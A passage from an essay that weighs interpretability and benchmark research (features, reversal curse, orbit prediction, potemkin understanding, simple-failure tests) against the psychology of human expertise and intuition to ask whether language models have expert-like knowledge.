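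Other results suggest that the associations are not specifically between words. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual in these examples, 20 were active in all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found using an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started from 1959, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The model reused this arithmetic where the text contained no explicit sum, although it describes its own method of addition wrongly.

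The claim that models hold only word associations is therefore false for at least one fairly small model. It is harder to say how often its knowledge is this well organised. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples, which they describe as existence proofs, from those successes. On the other prompts, the model may use equally orderly steps that the method misses, or many small associations with no simple summary.

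Calling a model's knowledge "associative" is also a weaker criticism than it sounds, because psychologists define chunks by strong associations among their members, and a schema is a network of associations too. Cash and Oppenheimer's objection holds only if a model's associations are of the wrong kind, for instance because they skip intermediate concepts or fail to carry over to new settings. The Dallas and journal examples are direct evidence against both of these faults in those cases.

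### What single neurons carry

Lindsey and colleagues used a substitute network because many researchers believed that a model's own neurons were too muddled to study. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons must pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If the packing is arbitrary, it would be a strange way for an expert to organise a subject.

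Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers could trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as learned features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

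Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things look that way because of how they developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things. He acknowledges that the 90% figure is weak, because it depends on the minimum activation counted and on what is considered a single thing.

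Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of this account. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. It added "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper in the first case and for the evangelist in the second. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

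Researchers agree less about how far these results extend. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so there can still be a lot to understand.

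Even if Cammarata is right, clean neurons would not show that a model has schemas. Chi's undergraduates had clear concepts of a spring and an inclined plane but lacked the right links between those concepts and the laws of mechanics. Shone and Dunlap's finding about facts is more relevant because it concerns which concepts contribute to an answer together, but it covers only the recall of single facts, not the choice of a method.

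### Facts that run in one direction

The best-known evidence of poor organisation is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". They invented celebrities so that the model could not have met the facts before. One training sentence, which *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reproduces, was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that had learned this sentence could say what Barrington had directed but did no better than chance when asked who directed the film. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real celebrities. It could name a star's parent (for example, Tom Cruise's mother) 79% of the time, but could name the star from the parent only 33% of the time.

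The cause lies in next-token prediction. When "Barrington" comes first in the sentence, training raises

P(film | Barrington, directed)

but nothing in that sentence trains the model to predict Barrington from the film. If the sentence is in the prompt, however, models can easily answer in either direction. They can make the inference, then, but the way they store a fact in training does not make it available for every question to which it is relevant.

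Developers can reduce the reversal curse by changing how they train models. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argued that adding more text would not remove it, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both orders. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same amount of computation.

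Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, then asked what such remedies change inside a model. Models given ordinary next-token training still scored near zero on their reversal tests, even though they saw many other facts in both directions. Training the models to recover words hidden in the sentences raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45% in a small version of Google's Gemma and 86% in BERT, an older kind of model that reads text in both directions. Accuracy fell back to zero when the models never had to recover the name that came first in the sentence.

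Coda-Forno and colleagues expected that if a model had learned a fact and its reverse as a single fact, its internal states for the two would resemble each other more than those for unrelated facts. They found no such extra resemblance, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from other steps between facts. The models seemed to have stored a separate entry for each direction. The researchers looked only for linear relations, so a more complicated link could exist, and they tested only small models.

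People also recall some things more easily in one direction. Few can recite the alphabet backwards as fast as forwards. Medical textbooks usually list symptoms under diseases, but doctors have to work from symptoms to a disease, and students need a lot of practice with cases before they can do this well. This suggests that experts gain two-way access to their knowledge partly by using it. But a person who has learned that Barrington directed a film can usually work out who directed it without further training, a flexibility the models lacked. The preeclampsia example shows that a model can go from symptoms to a disease, though its training data probably contained that link many times in both directions.

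### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Reversing a fact is a small demand compared with finding the law behind many facts. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions well by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

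Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using a small number of correct answers. If the network had organised its knowledge of orbits around gravity, it should have done this well, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described those predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search found the correct law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a simple method given the planets' true positions, speeds and masses.

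Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict the next move but lost some other information about the board.

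Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a network that cannot locate two bodies accurately cannot work out the distance between them. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added some noise in training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and measured how well a simple linear formula could read physical quantities from its activations, where 1 is a perfect fit:

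| Past positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse | Fit for the gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network represented orbits much as Kepler did when it had a long history of positions, but it represented the force when it had only two. The restriction helped considerably, because in Newtonian physics two successive positions are enough to determine the next one. Still, the experiment shows that transformers can represent the force, and that whether they do depends on choices their trainers make. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so training that rewards only prediction would favour the Keplerian organisation.

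Both experiments used small networks that had never read any physics. They test whether prediction alone leads to a deep law that took astronomers a very long time to find, whereas human experts learn Newton's law from a textbook. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025 that had certainly read about gravity (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt did not identify the values as forces, so the models first had to recognise that the problem was about gravity. Chi's students similarly had to see past the wording of a problem to the principle. The failure is real, but it is weak evidence about current systems because the test covered only five solar systems and developers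 have since replaced the models.

### The same output from different insides

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that standard training tends to organise a network's knowledge badly even when its output is perfect. Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to draw the same skull by the usual method, which reduces error step by step.

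The two pictures were practically the same. But when the researchers changed single weights in the Picbreeder network, they could open the skull's mouth or make one eye wink. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network represents one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. The researchers expect such a network to adapt and learn new things less well.

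The skull cannot confirm the hypothesis that large language models are organised this way, and the other findings are mixed. The two separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found for one fact look like fracture, and so do the different laws of gravity for different samples. The features shared between English, French and Chinese are evidence of the opposite, since a fractured model would have needed a separate piece of knowledge for each language. Cammarata's results, if they hold, suggest that entanglement is less common than people had feared. Language models may well be fractured on some subjects and unified on others, depending on how often and in how many contexts a fact or method came up in training.

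### Giving models the expert's tasks

A more direct comparison would give models the tasks that separate experts from novices, though some of those tasks don't transfer. Chase and Simon's recall test works because people can hold only a few items in mind, whereas a language model has access to the whole prompt while it answers. Chunks help people get around that limit, so a model has less need of them. Models do something loosely similar when they combine the tokens of a split word, such as the French "contraire" in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, into features for the word's meaning.

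The contrast between normal and scrambled positions does have a counterpart in language models. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) studied a small model trained only to predict the next character in written records of chess games. He could read the positions of the pieces from its activations almost perfectly. The model won about 70% of its games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, but only about 17% when each game began with 20 random moves. This drop resembles the master's trouble with scrambled boards, but part of it came from imitation. Only bad players reach such positions, and the model continued the game as a bad player would. Karvonen had found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to the players' skill, and when he pushed the activations in that direction, the win rate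 on the random boards rose to about 43%. A poor result on an unusual problem may therefore reflect what the model was trained to produce rather than the limits of what it knows.

The closest study on sorting by principle is about mathematics. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, asked GPT-4 to label mathematics problems with the skill needed to solve them and then to group the labels into broader ones. Models solved more problems when they were given worked examples with the same label as the new problem. The labels must have reflected something about how to solve the problems, as the doctoral students' categories did, because examples chosen for superficial similarity would have helped less.

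This shows that a model can sort by method when asked. Experts do so unprompted, as a first step towards a solution, and the study does not show that models do the same. Repeating Chi's experiment on a current model would not settle this, because textbooks describe the sorting task and its correct answer. A better test would give the model new problems that cross objects with principles, as Chi's second set did, and record which of its internal features are active while it solves them. If the model has an expert's schema, two problems that share only a principle should activate more of the same features than two problems that share only an object, such as a spring.

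### Degrees of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) take a middle position between crediting models with understanding and denying it. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each involving a different kind of connection inside the model.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding. A model has it when it has formed a feature that unites the different ways one thing can appear. The preeclampsia features, for example, respond both to the word and to a set of symptoms. The next level is understanding of the state of the world, which requires connections between features that match the facts and change as the facts do. A model that links Dallas to Texas has some of this, and one that tracks the pieces on a chessboard has more. The highest level is principled understanding, in which the model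 no longer relies on a collection of separate facts because it has found a compact procedure that generates them. Their clearest example is a small network that learns a form of clock arithmetic. It first memorises answers, then later in training develops a general method that works for sums it has never seen.

With these levels, we can describe the conflicting evidence without contradiction. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the first two levels for the geography of Texas. Vafa's transformer did not reach the third for gravity, though it predicted orbits very accurately. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model often runs several mechanisms in parallel, as the direct route from Dallas to Austin ran alongside the route through Texas. A model may therefore have a principled method but still use a shortcut on a particular question. Human experts may use shortcuts too, but they usually know when to stop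 relying on them.

Their account will not satisfy anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness or the ability to take responsibility for what one says. It is also hard to apply in practice, because researchers who want to credit a model with principled understanding of a subject must find the mechanism and show that the model relies on it across the whole subject. So far they have mostly managed this for small networks and narrow tasks.

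### From organisation to expertise

Claims about what happens inside a network need stricter checks than a plausible diagram. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that popular interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and standard statistics of the time found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The swap from Texas to California passes a fairly demanding test of this kind because it predicted a specific new answer, but many claims based only on reading a network's activations do not.

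The evidence about people, by contrast, is behavioural, since nobody has traced a schema through a physicist's neurons. Chase and Simon inferred chunks from chess players' pauses, and Chi and colleagues inferred schemas from how people sorted cards into piles. If such behaviour is enough to credit a person with organised knowledge, it should count for something in a model too, as long as the model could not have copied it from a textbook. A critic who denies that a model has expertise because its internal structure is disorganised is applying a test that human experts have not had to pass.

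If expertise were defined only by results, tangled organisation would not matter. The network that fitted ellipses was the better predictor of orbits, so an astronomer who wanted only predictions should have preferred it. Its organisation would matter to someone planning a space mission. A spacecraft leaves its ellipse once it fires its engine, and a system that has learned only the shape of past orbits has no basis for predicting where the spacecraft will go.

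## Success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones

The argument from depth starts from the claim that people learn the basics of a subject first, as a pianist learns chords before sonatas. Cash and Oppenheimer infer that true experts would "rarely, if ever" fail at the most basic tasks in their field. They cite one study from 2023 in which ChatGPT solved undergraduate mathematics problems and another in which it often got simple additions wrong. They conclude that its knowledge lacks foundations and that it only mimics what an expert might say.

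Treating failure on easy tasks as evidence of rote learning applies a rule about human learning to a system that learned differently. If a person could play a sonata but not a chord, we would assume she had learned the sonata by rote. A model with a similar record might also have learned by rote, but it might instead have learned its skills in a different order and find different things difficult. The argument works only if its defenders can rule out the second explanation.

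### Sher's simple questions

Cash and Oppenheimer took their advice about simple failures from Shlomi Sher's *On Artifice and Intelligence* (2023). Sher, a psychologist at Pomona College, compares testing a model to checking for a forgery. Developers train models to imitate what intelligent people write, so we should expect intelligent-looking answers whether or not the model understands them. A correct answer to a hard problem is therefore difficult to interpret, and Sher thinks failures on simple problems are more revealing. He suggests four ways to find them:

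- ask an easy question in an unfamiliar form;
- reduce a problem to its bare structure, so that word associations are no help;
- check whether a model that knows two facts also knows what immediately follows from them;
- reword a question slightly and see whether the answer changes.

In one of Sher's problems, Jack and Jill are sitting side by side, alone in a room. The person next to Jack is angry, and the person next to Jill is happy. Who is happy? The answer is Jack, but GPT-3 answered Jill, even though it could say that the person next to Jill was Jack. GPT-4 also got it wrong. When Sher asked GPT-4 four more times, it answered correctly once, answered incorrectly once, and claimed twice that the situation was contradictory.

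His questions about prime numbers are closer to a test of expertise. GPT-4 could explain Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, yet it usually answered that there are more fish in the sea than prime numbers. It also answered that if you split a prime number of pebbles into two groups, one group must contain a single pebble. These errors are more damaging than the one about Jack and Jill because they involve the concepts the proof uses.

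Sher accepts that people make silly mistakes too, but he is interested in what a mistake shows about how the right answers are produced. He argues that people who understand a proof work from a structured model of the subject, which also lets them answer elementary questions. GPT-4 could succeed with proofs and still fail elementary questions on the same subject. Sher found such failures easily, but he was looking for them and does not give failure rates.

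### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the same kind of gap. They started from why exams work on people. An exam can test a person's understanding of a concept with only a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

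They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a minimal set such that, for every interpretation f that a human might hold,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. We can safely infer the same about a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept, it has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

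For their main experiment they used a definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Reported potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
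|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Complete a haiku with a missing part | 0.40 | 40% |

The last two columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate. Guessing would get half of the classification answers right, so they doubled the rate to make 1 mean chance performance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling for making the results look worse, but then halves all three rates, although the researchers had doubled only one.

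Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradict themselves. They asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether its own answer was one. The paper doubles these rates as well. Before doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in under 2%. In a broader test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote and answered new questions on the same topic, then graded their answers. Claude, for instance, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. That holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, rather than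 from an ambiguous question or a slip in grading.

The study's most serious gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The LessWrong post's author points out that students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, which the keystone is supposed to rule out. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this. When they also required some correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, later performance was only modestly better. But the model then had to get ten further questions right, which someone who is right 95% of the time would manage only about 60% of the time. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and that seems right for haikus and rhymes.

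It is less obviously right for other tasks. One game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and sometimes with no number repeated. Plenty of people who understand Pareto optimality would make a mistake on this. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed the generation task for every game theory concept they had defined correctly, but rarely failed it for psychological biases. On biases, they did worst when they had to match psychologists' judgements of whether particular Reddit posts showed one, which are partly subjective.

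The formal definition is also very strict. A single wrong answer makes f differ from f*, so by that standard a poet who once misjudges a slant rhyme does not understand slant rhyme. A function also gives the same output every time, whereas models and people may answer the same question correctly on one occasion and wrongly on another. Still, the experiment shows that these seven models, none of which is a leading model today, could define many concepts much more reliably than they could use them.

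### Which simple failures remain

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026 on questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, wrote the questions and kept only those that at least three of four people solved and that at least one of several mid-2026 models had got wrong at least once. Each question has three close variants, making 136 families of four.

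They gave each prompt to 18 models six times. Besides the usual accuracy, they calculated the chance that a model would get every prompt in a family right on four attempts each. If a model answers prompt j correctly c_j times out of six, this is

∏ⱼ C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from n. The measure is demanding. A model with one wrong answer among its 24 attempts at a family scores only 5/15, or one third, for that family.

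The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 attempts to be right, was 85.8%. They got at least one attempt right in every family, so they can answer these questions but don't always do so. If errors were spread evenly and independently, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 attempts right only about 61% of the time. The observed figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular prompts.

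Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts had images. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. Basic arithmetic accounts for only three of the 136 families. The addition errors of 2023 therefore describe current models poorly. These models may still get an elementary question in words or numbers wrong, but they rarely do.

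Some visual tasks remain much harder for models than for people. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), published in July, six leading models tried 85 problems such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 did best, solving nine. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores may understate what current models can do, but the November results also suggest that simple failures have lasted longest in vision.

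### Uneven skill within one job

Researchers call this pattern a "jagged frontier" or "jagged intelligence", and it also appears within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

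A manager who saw only the first figure would badly overestimate the agents' ability to do the second job. But the gap is poor evidence for the argument from depth. Monitoring a training run doesn't build on writing serving code the way a sonata builds on chords, and many human researchers who are good at one would need help with the other. The tasks may also have differed in length, and the agents completed fewer of the longer ones. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March, though OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents.

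Vending-Bench, a long-running business simulation, produced a pattern more like the one Cash and Oppenheimer describe. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that every model in the 2025 study had some runs that went off course and never recovered, even though the business was deliberately simple. An employer would worry more about a shopkeeper who ran the business well for months and then lost track of it completely than about one who was mediocre throughout. Here too the models had the ability but did not apply it consistently.

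### Experts who fail at basics

Human experts also fail at basic tasks more often than the argument suggests. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in chest scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it. They could recognise a gorilla, but their attention was on finding nodules.

A different problem is that experts can forget or neglect the foundations of their field. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely a person with a positive test result is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in a thousand and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it, and nearly half answered 95%. Interpreting test results is a basic part of medicine,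 yet most of these people were probably good at other parts of it.

The premise still has some value despite these examples, since a cardiologist who could not take a pulse would be astonishing. Experts seem to be dependable on the basics they use every day and less so on those they learned once and seldom have to think about. A model's training does not guarantee such daily practice, so the model could lack basics that an expert retains through routine work.

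Comparisons with ordinary people also make some of the models' failures look less strange. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose to drive. That was better than 48 of the 53 models, but nobody would infer that the other 28.5% do not understand what a car wash is for, since they were probably in a hurry. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept for their exam, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The people answered only one prompt from each family, and no one measured their consistency over repeated attempts.

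Sher rules out inattention as an excuse for a model's errors, which leaves lack of understanding as the explanation. But a model that answers a question correctly five times and wrongly the sixth does not seem to lack the relevant knowledge. Models choose their words partly at random, so an unlucky choice can lead to something at least similar to a slip, an error that the model would usually avoid.

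### A different order of difficulty

Cash and Oppenheimer's claim is about basic tasks within an expert's own field, but many of the remaining failures are outside the field in question. Counting mugs in a photograph, for example, is not part of a mathematician's expertise. Lev Pontryagin, who lost his sight at 14 and became one of the leading topologists of the twentieth century, would have failed every visual question in these tests, but that would not show that his understanding of topology was shallow.

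What people find easy depends partly on what evolution has equipped them to do. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to get computers to play draughts like an adult than to see and move like a one-year-old. This is still true to some extent, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The expert questions that are hard for models also differ from those that are hard for people. In BrainBench, the neuroscience test described earlier, the correlation between a question's difficulty for models and its difficulty for people was low.

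Failure on a simple task is evidence of shallow knowledge when the simple task is part of the hard one. Even arithmetic may not be part of advanced mathematics in this sense. In a well-known story, Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the last century, was asked for an example of a prime number and suggested 57, which is 3 × 19. His work depended on knowing what a prime is, but not on recognising small primes. Sher tested GPT-4 for the first kind of knowledge with questions about pebbles and fish. The best examples from Mancoridis and colleagues are equally strong evidence, because nobody can write an ABAB poem without using the idea of a rhyme scheme. But writing one also requires knowing how words sound, and GPT-4o recognised afterwards that its own lines did not rhyme.

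Mancoridis and colleagues' framework also weakens the argument from depth. They say that we cannot interpret a model's exam success as we would a person's, because models may misunderstand in ways that people do not. If so, the same applies to its failures. A student's confusion about an easy question suggests that a whole body of later knowledge is unsound, but a model's confusion may be confined to that question, or it may extend to topics where no human teacher would look for it.

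Failing at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones is a problem for users even if the model's knowledge is deep. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that one skill often predicts similar skills in a person but not in a model. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that "failure type" matters as well as the number of failures, because people find it difficult to work with a system whose mistakes they cannot anticipate. A model that made more errors, but where people expected them, might be easier to supervise.

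### When the failures disappear

Sher expected his examples to go out of date. GPT-4 could already answer a question that GPT-3 had failed, about whether a human or a dog is better at mathematics. He also saw that once a test is published, people discuss the right answer online, their discussion enters the training data, and the next model can pass by imitating them. A later model's success on the Jack and Jill problem is therefore weak evidence that it understands the problem.

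This is a fair point about published questions, but as a general defence it makes the argument impossible to refute, because any failure would count as evidence that the model is shallow and any success would be put down to good imitation. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro calls this pattern the "mimicry trap", in which people acknowledge a performance but deny that it is evidence of intelligence because they have already decided that the performer has none. He finds the same response in the eighteenth-century reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman who published poetry, and in debates about animals. Sher partly avoids the trap by calling his conclusion tentative and saying that it should depend on how models produce their answers, once researchers can work that out.

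New questions offer a quicker test. Kelly and colleagues collected 544 prompts that earlier models sometimes failed, and they keep 432 of them private. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out after the collection was finished, and the best of these got nearly all the prompts right on the first try. Memorised answers cannot explain this. Developers may have trained their models on similar questions, since the researchers started from failures shared widely on social media, but students also show that they have learned something by answering new questions after practising similar ones.

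The evidence from hard tasks has changed too. Sher could discount GPT-4's account of Euclid's proof because people had been explaining that proof for more than two thousand years. Kelly and colleagues' list of recent advances at the limits of what models can do includes a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The hypothesis is a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Models had no earlier proof of it to imitate, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. To show that the knowledge behind the proof is shallow, a critic would need to find the same model making mistakes about something the proof depends on, such as what a prime number is.

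## Intuition and tacit knowledge

Experts often cannot give the steps behind their judgements, whereas a proof in Lean must give every step. A nurse may sense that a baby is ill before she can name a symptom, and a physicist may put a paper aside after one look. Cash and Oppenheimer doubt that models can have this ability, writing that chatbots' associative knowledge leaves "no room for intuition". This seems to conflict with the best-known psychological account of intuition, which treats it as a form of association.

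### Intuition as recognition

The account comes from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess players with William Chase. Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, calls an answer intuitive when it comes quickly and the expert cannot describe in detail how she reached it. A cue in the situation gives her access to information in her memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he concludes. One of his examples is a cook who knows at once how long a dish needs in the oven and attributes this to experience. People recognise a friend's face in the same way, without knowing which features they rely on.

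Experts combine recognition with analysis. According to Simon, a chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once chooses moves almost entirely by recognition. She plays only a little worse than in a tournament, where she has time to calculate.

The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar among fire crew commanders. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recount that the commanders usually thought of only one plan, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and turned to another only if they could not fix it. They had learned which plan to think of first from more than a decade of real and imagined fires.

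Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers then questioned them closely about particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers later used the cues to train new nurses.

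### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman came to the subject as a sceptic. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Instead they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

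1. The environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, even if nobody can yet say what they are.
2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares fail the first, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Misleading feedback can also teach false intuitions. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

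These conditions apply to models too. In pre-training, a model gets immediate feedback on every token, which is more than a nurse gets, but this feedback is based on what somebody wrote next, not on whether the baby was infected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is closer to the nurse's experience because it rewards correct answers. Training on people's preferences can be more like the typhoid ward, because people may reward a wrong answer that they like. A model's quick judgement about code therefore deserves more trust than its quick judgement about a share price, even if both sound fluent.

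Even good professionals have reliable intuitions about only part of their work. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. Uneven skill within one job is normal for people as well as models, though models may have stranger gaps.

### Knowing more than one can tell

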